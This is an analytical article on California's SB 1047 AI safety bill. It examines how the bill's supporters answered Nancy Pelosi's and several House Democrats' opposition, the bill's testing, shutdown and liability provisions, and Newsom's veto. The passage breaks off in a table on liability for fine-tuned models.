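# How supporters of California's SB 1047 answered Nancy Pelosi

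## Pelosi's statement and who answered it

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to test whether their models could cause a catastrophe and to take precautions against one. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it. Three organisations sponsored it, which in California means they formally backed the bill and helped shape it: Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group; Economic Security California Action; and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies on behalf of a research non-profit, the Center for AI Safety. OpenAI, Google, Meta and venture capital firms opposed the bill, ABC News reported in *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*.

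On 16 August 2024, twelve days before the State Assembly voted on SB 1047, Nancy Pelosi announced her opposition to the bill. Pelosi, a former Speaker of the US House who represented San Francisco in Congress, had no formal role in passing state bills, but she was influential among Democrats. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, described her as the "most powerful legislator" in the party of Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom, who would have to sign or veto it, was also a Democrat.

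### What the bill required

The version that reached Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models". Until 2027 that meant a model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million, or one made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. The RAND researcher Lennart Heim told TIME in June 2024 that no existing system qualified. The developer's duties concerned "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it; and other harms of similar severity. Before training, the developer had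 to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the means to shut down the training run and every copy still under its control, and publish a redacted safety protocol describing its tests. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take "reasonable care" to put safeguards in place. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It had to consider guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, but did not have to follow it.

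From 2026 an independent auditor would check each developer's compliance every year, and a senior executive would sign an annual statement to the state attorney general. Developers could not stop or punish employees who reported a breach or an unreasonable risk to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner. The attorney general could sue over violations and seek damages or an injunction. The main fine was up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation. It applied only where a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The amendments of 15 August had softened several of these terms. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show that legislators dropped a planned state office, the Frontier Model Division, and replaced a certification under penalty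 of perjury with the ordinary signed statement. They narrowed the ban on releasing models that "can" cause critical harm to those that "will", but brought the audits forward from 2028. The bill also provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, which would start only once the legislature funded it.

News reports sometimes described the attorney general's powers too narrowly. KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'* reported that the state could no longer sue a company for negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. But under the final text, an imminent threat was enough for a fine, and the clause on injunctions did not mention harm. The difference matters for the replies to Pelosi because supporters called the bill "light-touch" and critics feared the lawsuits.

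### What Pelosi said

Pelosi began by saying that AI had been a central concern of President Biden and Congress for the past few years. She said both chambers had consulted academics, entrepreneurs and others early on, and the question was becoming whether Congress should legislate standards and guardrails, and which ones. A bipartisan House task force led by two Californians, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, was continuing this work. *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047*, an archived copy on Longterm Wiki, preserves most of her text and the links she included.

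Pelosi then said that "many of us in Congress" viewed the bill as "well-intentioned but ill informed". She relied on Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, who had written to Wiener on 7 August. Lofgren began her letter, which House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published, by saying that she rarely contacts the California Legislature about state bills and had not expected this one to move quickly. Her main complaint was that Wiener had focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected demonstrable ones.

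Pelosi's second claim was that SB 1047 would be "more harmful than helpful" to the leadership she wanted from California in protecting consumers, data and intellectual property. On this point, she cited a letter of 15 August in which eight California Democrats in the House asked Newsom to veto the bill. The signers were Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. They feared the bill would have a "pernicious impact" on American competitiveness in AI.

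Pelosi referred readers to Fei-Fei Li for a better approach, describing the Stanford computer scientist as California's top AI academic. Li had argued in *Fortune* on 6 August that the bill would unintentionally stifle innovation and hurt the American AI ecosystem. Pelosi also praised the "moonshot mentality" that Li had urged Biden to adopt, meaning a large public push for AI education and research.

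She ended by pointing to the many other AI proposals before the California legislature. TechCrunch's *Nancy Pelosi criticizes California AI bill as 'ill-informed'* quoted her closing call for legislation that would be a "model for the nation". This is slightly at odds with her opening. Since she wanted California to write a model law, she seems to have objected to this bill more than to the idea of a state AI law.

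Pelosi did not name any provision that would do the harm she predicted. Anyone who wanted to answer her on substance had to answer Lofgren, the eight members or Li instead, which is largely what the bill's supporters did. Her case is also somewhat weaker because Li and Lofgren were writing about the bill before it was amended, and the congressional letter is dated the same day as the committee vote that adopted the amendments. However, the duties to test, to prepare for a shutdown and to submit to audits all survived the amendments, so objections to those duties still applied.

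### The replies

Senator Wiener answered Pelosi at once, and his office had the response online by mid-morning on 17 August. He said he respectfully and strongly disagreed with her and described the bill as a "straight-forward, common-sense, light-touch" measure in keeping with Biden's executive order on AI. His main point was that all the large AI laboratories had already promised to run the safety tests the bill would require, and that some people were now claiming those same tests would harm innovation.

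Wiener had given a fuller answer five days earlier, in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), dated 11 August. It answers Lofgren's objections under seven headings, from the choice of risks to the fear that companies would leave the state. Wiener also complained politely that her letter was the first he had heard of her concerns, and offered to talk at any time. Because Pelosi relied so heavily on Lofgren, this earlier letter answers Pelosi's argument in far more detail than his direct reply to her.

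Sunny Gandhi, vice president of political affairs at Encode Justice, was the other supporter who wrote to Pelosi directly. Gandhi addressed *Setting the Record Straight* to her and the eight House members together. Gandhi's letter is undated, but its reference to their statements "last week" places it in the week of 19 August. Gandhi treated Pelosi's statement as repeating the congressional letter and focused on that letter's arguments about testing, open-source models (whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), the effect on California and the balance between present and future risks. Gandhi then asked all nine to retract their opposition if the bill passed the Assembly, and the House members to withdraw their advice to veto it.

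Pelosi still opposed the bill on 29 August, the morning after the Assembly passed it. She told KQED's *Forum* programme that California had a responsibility "to do the right thing" and that this bill "does not do the job". She again called it well-intentioned but ill-informed.

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who helped found the study of internet law, published an essay on 30 August criticizing the House members' letters. He had already backed the bill with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who both hold the Turing Award, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both legislative chambers on 7 August, the same day that Lofgren wrote to Wiener. They called the bill "the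 bare minimum for effective regulation" and rebutted AI investors and other unnamed opponents.

Bengio followed on 15 August with an article in *Fortune* rebutting the one Li had published there nine days earlier. When Pelosi referred readers to Li the next day, she did not mention this reply from a researcher of at least equal standing.

| Date (2024) | Supporter | Addressed to | Relation to Pelosi's statement |
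|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Bengio and colleagues | Newsom and legislative leaders | Earlier; answers investors and other opponents |
| 11 August | Wiener | Lofgren | Earlier; answers a letter Pelosi later cited |
| 15 August | Bengio | Readers of *Fortune* | Earlier; answers the Li article Pelosi later cited |
| By 17 August | Wiener | Pelosi | Direct reply |
| Week of 19 August | Gandhi | Pelosi and the eight House members | Direct reply, mostly to the congressional letter |
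| 30 August | Lessig | General readers | Later; answers the members' letters |

Several prominent supporters are missing from the later rows. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, did not mention Pelosi in the statements he gave to Wiener's office on the bill's passage, and neither did Hinton or Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Action Fund. The Center's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, from the second half of August, defends the bill at some length without mentioning Pelosi or the congressional letter. It describes the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as perhaps the most prominent critic and recommends an earlier open letter in which Wiener answered that firm and the startup incubator Y Combinator. Russell's contribution was his signature on the letter of 7 August.

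In those weeks, these people spoke about the bill itself. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, released by his office on 28 August, quoted Hendrycks calling the vote "a landmark moment for AI safety" and asking for "workable solutions" as models grew more powerful. Calvin stressed that the text followed months of negotiation with companies, academics and open-source developers. That bears on the charge of ignorance, though he did not present it as a reply to anyone. Hinton said that forty years earlier nobody, himself included, would have predicted how far AI would progress. He wanted "legislation with real teeth" and thought California was a natural place to begin, since the technology had taken off there. Elon Musk, an unlikely ally whom Wiener said he was no fan of, posted on 26 August that it was a tough call but that the state should probably pass the bill.

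### The votes and the veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August by 49 votes to 15, according to Wiener's office. The Senate, which had approved an earlier version in May, gave final approval the next day by 29 to 9, as the office announced in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Other sources give different Assembly counts. KQED reported an early tally of 41 to 16, and the roll call in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists 48 members in favour. By any of these counts, the bill passed the legislature despite the opposition of Pelosi and eight other members of Congress.

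Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his veto message he objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. Wiener found the message contradictory. In a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he said the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and he called any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". But he was glad that Newsom accepted that the risks were real and that California had a role in reducing them.

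It is hard to say how much Pelosi influenced the veto. Longterm Wiki's summary credits her with adding to the political momentum behind it but offers no evidence, and she had not made Newsom's complaint about small models. The bill's sponsors did not blame her in their responses on the day of the veto. Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, blamed the "enduring power and influence" of the technology industry, Calvin called the veto a dangerous gamble with public safety, and Gandhi promised to keep fighting. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower Wiener bill on transparency in frontier AI (Governor Newsom's office, 2025).

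## Whether the bill was ill-informed: risks, experts and motives

Pelosi left it to her colleagues to explain, in their letters, what was ill-informed about SB 1047. In the letter of 15 August, quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), the eight House members told Newsom that methods for understanding and reducing AI's safety risks were "still in their infancy". They also thought the bill was "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs. Lofgren had made much the same complaints in her earlier letter to Wiener, which House Science Committee Democrats published. She added that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models, and cited a February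 2024 paper on open models by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues.

### Hypothetical risks and present harms

Wiener objected to the word "existential". In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, he wrote that "Terminator" scenarios were not the bill's focus. He was worried about AI helping someone create a new pathogen or mount a cyberattack that shut down the electric grid or the banks. He noted that Biden's executive order covered the same dangers, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic had identified chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a potential threat from their models.

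The bill's definition of critical harm mostly supports Wiener, since its thresholds fall far short of human extinction. But Lofgren had some grounds for reading the bill as she did. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis from June, praised the bill as a framework for overseeing AI given the risk of a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". Wiener's reply also no longer answered the complaint once the eight members added "extreme misuse scenarios" to it, because that phrase fairly describes what the bill covered.

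In *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, Lessig (2024) could not tell whether the members of Congress who used the word "hypothetical" thought such catastrophes were impossible or only uncertain. If they were impossible, there was no reason for the bill, but he doubted that members of Congress had the expertise to be sure of that. If they were uncertain, the absence of casualties so far proved little, because the bill was meant to prevent the first ones. He pointed out that there was also little evidence of mass casualties from bioengineering, and asked whether that was a reason not to regulate it.

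This is a good answer to Lofgren's remark about evidence, although it leaves open how likely a catastrophe has to be before a law is worth its drawbacks. His jab about expertise was less fair. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) had told the Assembly speaker on 19 August that the House science committee had held fifteen hearings since 2019 with AI risks as a major focus, and that its staff included scientists and engineers.

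On present harms, Wiener's answer was that other bills dealt with them. Congress often combines proposals on a subject into one package, he explained, while Sacramento considers them one at a time. He listed nine AI bills then before the legislature:

- AB 1856 extended the crime of "revenge porn" to deepfakes, and SB 933 extended child pornography law to AI-generated images.
- AB 2655 and AB 2839 restricted deceptive election content, and AB 2355 required political advertisements made with AI to disclose it.
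- AB 2930 would have made developers and users of automated decision tools assess their impact, which was his answer on discrimination.
- SB 942 and AB 3211 would help people recognise AI-generated content, and AB 1836 protected the likenesses of the dead.

Wiener added that the session had begun with more than 50 AI bills, and about 30 were still under consideration. Some of the companies opposing SB 1047 were opposing those bills too.

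Gandhi conceded that SB 1047 did nothing about deepfakes or misinformation. He said Encode Justice also worked on those problems, and that legislators did not have to choose between present and future harms. Lessig compared the members' argument to rejecting a wildfire bill because it did not cover floods.

The comparison is apt. The objection would matter if SB 1047 had crowded out laws on present harms, but it did not. Tony Samp, a lawyer at DLA Piper, told Roll Call that Newsom signed 17 other AI bills that session. Still, the companion bills left gaps. None of the nine on Wiener's list concerned the environment or lost jobs, and according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, a court soon struck down one of the new deepfake laws as unconstitutional.

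Lofgren and Eshoo had a better objection. They argued that the federal government should stop people from using AI to make biological or chemical weapons by controlling the physical tools needed to make them. They added that a California law would have little effect on a malicious user who could download an open-source model released in another state. Neither Gandhi nor Lessig answered this. The objection is strong for weapons that require a laboratory and materials. But the bill also covered cyberattacks, which require neither, and the objection doesn't apply to them.

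### The science of testing

Lofgren objected that developers had no standardised way to confirm "with confidence" that a system could cause a critical harm, and she asked the legislature to set the bill aside for further study. Gandhi replied that society should not "wait for perfect information about risk before mitigating risk". He argued that the bill required only reasonable care and, like Wiener, pointed to the laboratories' existing promises to run such tests. Wiener similarly argued that a legislature that waited for completely clear standards would never pass anything.

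Some opponents did prefer to wait. According to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, a representative of Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, said lawmakers should address AI harms as they arise. But Lofgren had not asked for perfect information, and a company's promise to run a test does not show that the test works.

The best evidence on this point comes from a document that the supporters cited, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). This guidance, from a body within NIST, listed seven obstacles to measuring the risk that people will misuse a model. A model's score on one task may not predict its performance on a related one. Cheap early tests may suggest a dangerous ability that more realistic tests do not confirm. Even a well-measured ability may be a poor guide to real harm, since an attacker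 may also need equipment and materials, or may already have better tools than AI. The institute described methods for evaluating safeguards as "nascent". These limitations support Lofgren, and the point about materials supports her argument for physical controls.

The institute still advised developers to estimate a model's dangerous abilities before building it, decide how much risk was unacceptable, and measure the risk and bring it under control before release. SB 1047 demanded something close to this, but the institute's advice was voluntary, while a Californian developer could have been sued under the bill.

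The bill's drafters made some allowance for the immaturity of safety tests. Under the final text from the California Legislature, a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would consider how its safety protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, so the standard would have risen as testing improved. The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk was harder to reconcile with immature tests. It required developers to judge the risk, but the tests of 2024 could not reliably show either that a model posed such a risk or that it did not.

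### The dispute over federal guidance

Lofgren also wrote that the bill required firms to "adhere to" voluntary guidance from industry and NIST "which does not yet exist". Gandhi called this "incorrect on two counts", saying that the bill did not require adherence and that NIST had released guidance in July.

Gandhi was right about the requirement, since the final text only required developers to "consider" such guidance. Lofgren's description fits an older version. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the March text made developers "implement all covered guidance", including NIST's, unless they could first show that a model was safe. In June the Assembly privacy committee's amendments replaced that duty with "shall consider". Lofgren may have been working from the earlier text, but she wrote about seven weeks after the committee set out the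 change.

She was also mistaken, at least about the final text, in saying that the bill based liability on this guidance. A court would have weighed the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with others, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks. None of these factors mentions NIST. But the bill did require developers to consider the guidance, so a developer that ignored NIST altogether could have violated that duty.

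It is less clear whether the guidance existed. NIST announced the institute's document as a draft on 26 July 2024 and accepted comments until 9 September, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). It was still a draft the following year, when NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments on a second version until 15 March 2025. NIST did finish a broader document on 26 July 2024, a profile of the risks of generative AI, which Wiener cited to show that the agency was concerned about chemical and biological weapons.

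Lofgren was wrong to suggest that developers would have had nothing to consult, but right that there was no settled federal standard for the most important tests. Gandhi left out that the detailed guidance was a draft. Wiener gave the most accurate account. He told Lofgren that NIST had not issued final guidance, described the July document as a detailed draft, and argued that the bill would not go out of date because it referred to evolving standards.

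### Whether AI had already helped with biological weapons

Gandhi told Pelosi and the House members that critical harms were "no longer purely hypothetical". Part of his evidence was that AI systems "have already provided practical assistance with acquiring biological weapons".

Other supporters were more careful. Relying on a Bloomberg report, Wiener wrote that models were "rapidly approaching" a dangerous level of ability in this area. He quoted Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected AI would soon be able to create novel pathogens. Bengio and colleagues said the exact nature and timing of the risks "remain uncertain".

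Gandhi did not say which systems had helped, what the help consisted of, or whether a determined person could have found the same information elsewhere. That last question mattered because the bill excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from other public sources. The evidence that supporters put forward in August 2024 justified "approaching" but not "already". Gandhi had stronger evidence in a study in which researchers had turned GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model, into a system with rudimentary web-hacking abilities, though such abilities fall far short of causing $500 million in damage to critical infrastructure.

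### Li against Bengio and Hinton

Both sides appealed to famous scientists, Pelosi to Li and Gandhi to Bengio and Hinton, whom he described as two of the most cited researchers in AI. He wrote that lawmakers should listen first to "the experts who laid the very foundation for the field". In *Fortune*, Brice (2024) emphasized the contrast in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* by setting the "Godmother of AI" against two of its "godfathers".

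Counting eminent names does not settle much, partly because these experts were mostly addressing different questions. Li was mainly concerned about the bill's effect on smaller developers and open-source AI, while Bengio and Hinton were vouching for the seriousness of the risks. There was some direct disagreement elsewhere. Lofgren and Eshoo cited House testimony by the linguist Emily Bender, which they said contradicted many of the bill's assumptions. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, told KQED that the bill should address harmful uses instead of regulating the technology.

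Pelosi's description of the bill as "ill-informed" makes more sense as a claim that Wiener had listened to the wrong experts, or drawn the wrong conclusions from them. It would be unfair as a claim that he had consulted no one. He published an outline in September 2023 and the full bill about five months later. By the time he replied to Lofgren, he had spent a year consulting industry, academics and national security experts, and the bill had gone through four policy committees, a fiscal committee and a floor vote.

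Some supporters complained about Li's funding. An article quoted by Astral Codex Ten pointed out that Andreessen Horowitz, one of the bill's fiercest opponents, had backed the billion-dollar start-up she founded, and that neither her *Fortune* article nor the congressional statements mentioned it. Readers deserved to know this, but it does not refute her arguments. Supporters faced similar accusations. According to the same blog, Hendrycks gave away about $20 million of equity in an AI company after critics called it a conflict of interest.

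Li's later record is also hard to reconcile with the complaint that she opposed regulation on behalf of an investor. After the veto, Newsom appointed her to a working group on frontier AI, and she led its report with Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. The report called for more openness about developers' safety practices, clear reporting of adverse events and strong protection for whistleblowers. Encode (2025), formerly Encode Justice, used it to argue for SB 53.

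### Suspicions about Pelosi's motives

Some of the bill's supporters suspected that Pelosi had reasons she was not giving. Astral Codex Ten, drawing on anonymous sources in the campaign for the bill, suggested three: she had friends and donors among technology investors, her own investments leaned towards AI, and Wiener was a potential rival to her daughter, Christine Pelosi, for her House seat once she retired. Politico had reported the possible contest while the bill was still before the Assembly. The suggested motives are conjecture. The blog presented the theories about her investments and her daughter as conspiratorial, and offered no evidence that any of the three had affected her decision.

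Speaking on KQED, Pelosi rejected the story about her daughter. "They don't know what they're talking about," she said of Politico, adding that her opposition had "nothing to do with elections". According to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026), Wiener won the seat in November 2026, defeating Connie Chan, a San Francisco supervisor Pelosi had endorsed.

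The supporters who wrote to Pelosi directly did not make these accusations. Gandhi came closest when he said her side's arguments echoed industry talking points, but he allowed that this might be unintentional. Wiener became blunter with time, and in The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* (2025) he called the eight members' letter "bad-faith whataboutism" and said members of Congress had never lobbied against any of his other bills. The letters give little support for the charge of bad faith. Lofgren and Eshoo praised the August amendments and supported the whistleblower protections and CalCompute, which would be odd if they had simply wanted to defeat the bill on the industry's behalf.

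### What the polls found

Gandhi told the nine Democrats that voters also disagreed with them, citing a poll in which 77 per cent of likely California voters supported SB 1047. He did not give the wording of the question, and poll wording was disputed in this campaign. According to Astral Codex Ten, opponents had released a poll with a heavily slanted description of the bill. Supporters responded by working out a neutral wording with people from the other side, and a poll using it found 62 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against. This is the better figure because both sides helped word the question. It is 15 points lower than Gandhi's but still a large majority, and the blog reported strong support among Democrats, Republicans and technology workers.

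Gandhi could fairly cite the polling against politicians who claimed to be protecting Californians. But it is weak evidence on whether the bill was well-informed, because few respondents can have known much about its testing or audit rules beyond what the pollster told them.

### The professors' prediction

Bengio and colleagues wrote on 7 August 2024 that stripping out the bill's basic measures would be "a historic mistake", and that this would become "even more evident within a year" as more capable systems appeared. They were largely right about the growth of the risks. The working group that Newsom set up after his veto reported in June 2025. According to a statement in the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, the group emphasised the growing evidence of severe risks such as AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. A release on SB 53 from Senator Wiener's office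 quoted the group's finding that frontier companies' own reporting, including that of OpenAI and Anthropic, "reveals concerning capability jumps across threat categories". These accounts come from the campaign for SB 53, but the report itself is harder to dismiss as partisan, because Newsom commissioned it and Li helped lead it. By the end of 2025, The New Republic was referring to reports that AI could carry out large-scale cyberattacks and engineer bioweapons. The objection that the risks were hypothetical was therefore much weaker in 2026 than when Pelosi relied on it. But greater danger does not prove that SB 1047's remedies would have worked, and the objection that testing was immature held up better. In 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still described AI auditing as a "nascent industry" that needed time to grow.

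## Whether the bill would harm innovation

Pelosi's claim that SB 1047 would do more harm than good rested largely on a prediction that it would hurt California's AI industry, which she took from Li and the congressional letter. Li (2024), in *‘The Godmother of AI’*, expected the bill to hurt "little tech", universities and the public sector most. She thought developers would become defensive if they were liable for misuse they could not foresee, and that a compulsory "kill switch" would scare programmers away from open-source models, which students and academics depend on. The eight House members who signed the letter told Newsom that the bill created "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit", as Roll Call reported. Lofgren had warned Wiener that companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". Large companies made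 similar predictions, including Meta, which told lawmakers that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

### Start-ups and the cost threshold

Supporters answered that the bill did not apply to small companies. Wiener told Lofgren that the $100 million threshold excluded "the vast majority of AI developers", and Gandhi wrote in CalMatters' *California shouldn’t buy Big Tech talking point* that for most start-ups and researchers it would be "business as usual". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) explained that an early version of the bill counted only computing power, and that Wiener added the dollar threshold because computing gets cheaper and the bill might eventually have covered small firms.

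Li was therefore wrong to suggest that "budding coders and entrepreneurs" would have to predict every use of their models. She accepted that academic models fell below the threshold, but objected that the bill would cover them if public investment in AI grew. But a university able to spend $100 million on one training run would no longer be a small developer.

Opponents had a better argument about start-ups' dependence on larger companies. Lofgren pointed out that small companies cannot afford to build advanced models and depend on bigger companies to release them. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, also feared that start-ups would have to rely on proprietary systems. The cost threshold does not answer this argument, because start-ups exempt from the bill could still lose access to released models. The argument's strength depends on whether the bill would have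 discouraged companies like Meta from publishing their models.

Lofgren and Eshoo added that if only a few large firms had to comply, those firms might capture the regulator. The bill offered some protection against this by barring members of the board that would approve its regulations from having a financial interest in a regulated company. It also reserved one of the board's nine seats for the open-source community, though another was for the AI industry.

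A group of trade associations and think tanks called the threshold itself unworkable in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024). The threshold depended on the "average market prices of cloud compute", but large customers negotiate their own discounts. This might have caused disputes over models that cost around $100 million, but it would not have affected a start-up spending $5 million.

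### What a legal duty would add to the companies' promises

Wiener pointed Pelosi to promises that the large laboratories had made to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. Bengio (2024) made the same point to Li in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, as did the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another supporter, in his open letter *Dear Fei-Fei*. If the companies intended to keep their promises, the bill could hardly ruin them.

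Lessig gave two reasons why a law was necessary. People in the industry had said that existing safety guidelines were often inadequate, and whistleblowers had revealed that some companies did not follow their own. He saw the bill's audits and whistleblower protections as the answer to both problems. Without such checks, he argued, safety was "something they can promise but that they have no effective obligation to deliver". Bengio added that a legal duty would "level the competitive playing field", since careful companies would no longer be at a disadvantage to careless ones.

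Later events gave Bengio some support. AI News' *California's new AI safety law* (2025) reported that OpenAI has said it may "adjust" its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. In the same article, Billen, of Encode, said some companies were starting to skimp on safety testing and on the reports they publish about their models.

The bill would have required more than companies had promised, so their promises were limited evidence of how much it would burden them. Under the final text, a developer would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and keep its test records for five years after a model left public use. For a model that cost $100 million in computing, the fine for a first violation could have reached $10 million. A company could sincerely support testing and still not want a court to decide whether it had tested well enough.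 Wiener's charge of inconsistency was fair against anyone who said that the tests themselves would stifle innovation, but less fair against those who feared the lawsuits.

### Leaving California or withholding models

Gandhi told Pelosi and the House members that Silicon Valley's history did not support the threat that companies would leave. He quoted AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley professor who studies regional economies: "the Silicon Valley ecosystem isn't going away because of reasonable regulation". Wiener said people had also wrongly predicted an exodus over California's data privacy law. Both men added that moving would not help companies avoid the bill, because it applied to any developer doing business in California, the world's fifth-largest economy.

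The final text supports them on this, although it never mentions doing business in the state. It defined a developer by the size and cost of the training run, regardless of location, so a company that moved its headquarters to Texas but kept its Californian customers would probably still have had to comply. Saxenian's argument is less conclusive than Gandhi made it sound, because she was describing regulation with "a small burden of compliance", and opponents denied that SB 1047's burden would be small.

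A company could withhold a model from California without leaving the state. Lofgren's letter gave the example of Meta, which had decided in July 2024 not to release its advanced multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) in the European Union because of what she called Europe's "precautionary rules". Gandhi's reply that no sensible company would abandon California's economy does not address this case. Meta kept doing business in Europe, a much larger market than California, and withheld only those models.

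Still, the same tactic would have helped little under SB 1047, because the duties began before training and the ban on releasing a dangerous model was not limited to releases in California. Meta, based in Menlo Park, could not have escaped these requirements by blocking Californian users unless a court had narrowed the law's reach outside the state. A foreign laboratory with little Californian business would have had more reason to stay out of the state. A Californian company could more easily have reduced its legal risk by keeping a model closed.

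### Public trust

Bengio expected the bill to "bolster public confidence in AI development" when many people doubted that companies were acting responsibly. In their joint letter, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI companies needed this confidence to succeed. They compared AI with aircraft and medicines, which industry and government together had made safe, and blamed relaxed oversight for the failures at Boeing.

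Li agreed that AI policy should "build consumer confidence" but thought this bill would not. Neither she nor Bengio offered much evidence. Gandhi cited a poll in which 66 per cent of voters did not trust technology companies to prioritise AI safety on their own. The poll does not show that this distrust was holding the industry back or that SB 1047 would have fixed it. The R Street coalition replied that Europe had regulated technology heavily and failed to build a vibrant industry. That comparison is also weak, because Europe's technology sector differs from California's in many other ways. Bengio may have been right about trust, but his claim was the least supported part of the case for the bill.

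### The shutdown duty

Lofgren wrote that no entrepreneur would build a product on an AI system "if the developer could pull the plug at any time". Wiener replied in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that a developer would only have to be able to shut down models in its own possession, and would not be responsible for shutting down other people's copies of a model it had released openly.

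The bill was not clear about this in early August, although Wiener said it was. According to Brookings, an amendment of 20 June limited the duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer", but also applied it to "a covered model" without that limit. "Derivatives" already included unmodified copies, so the second phrase could have meant a model on thousands of other people's computers. The August amendments added the limit for covered models too. Li and Lofgren misread the bill's purpose, but its wording gave them some excuse. Pelosi had less excuse for relying on Li's version on 16 August, the day after the committee adopted the change. Lofgren and Eshoo did not repeat the complaint in their letter of 19 August.

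Lessig compared the shutdown duty to requiring circuit breakers in electrical grids, which nobody thinks destroys the market for electrical products. He argued that businesses might prefer to build on a model that someone could stop before it caused a catastrophe. The comparison slightly understates the risk to customers, because a circuit breaker trips automatically, whereas an AI developer would decide when to cut them off. But companies that rent access to a closed model already accept that risk, and those running their own copy of an open model would not have faced it from the developer.

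Supporters did not mention a related clause that would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down a customer's resources, including those running an open model. The clause applied only to customers using enough computing power to train a covered model, so it would have affected few start-ups.

### Who would have answered for a modified model

The harder dispute was over liability. Lofgren said the bill would hold the original developer liable "for a party misusing their technology downstream", and that developers would therefore stop releasing open models. Lessig answered "Wrong", and Gandhi said that responsibility passed to anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning the model.

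To test these claims against the bill's final text, suppose that Firm A trains and publishes a covered model, and Firm B downloads a copy and fine-tunes it.

If Firm B spends $2 million, it has no duties under the bill. The sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* stressed that no agency could lower the $10 million threshold. Firm A must still take reasonable care over its own model, and its tests must allow for how others might modify it. The blogger TheZvi defended this rule in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, arguing that the original developer had done most of the work.

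Whether Firm B becomes a developer by spending $15 million depends on how much computing that buys. Firm B must spend over $10 million and also use at least 3 × 10^25 operations, a second condition that Gandhi left out. The threshold for new models is 10^26 operations and $100 million. At that price, $15 million buys only 1.5 × 10^25 operations, half of what is needed, so Firm B would reach the threshold only if computing cost half that much or less.

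| Firm B's fine-tuning | Firm B's duties | Firm A's duties |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | None | Reasonable care over its own model, allowing for modifications by others |
| $15 million, fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations | None | The same, and reasonable care over Firm B's version |
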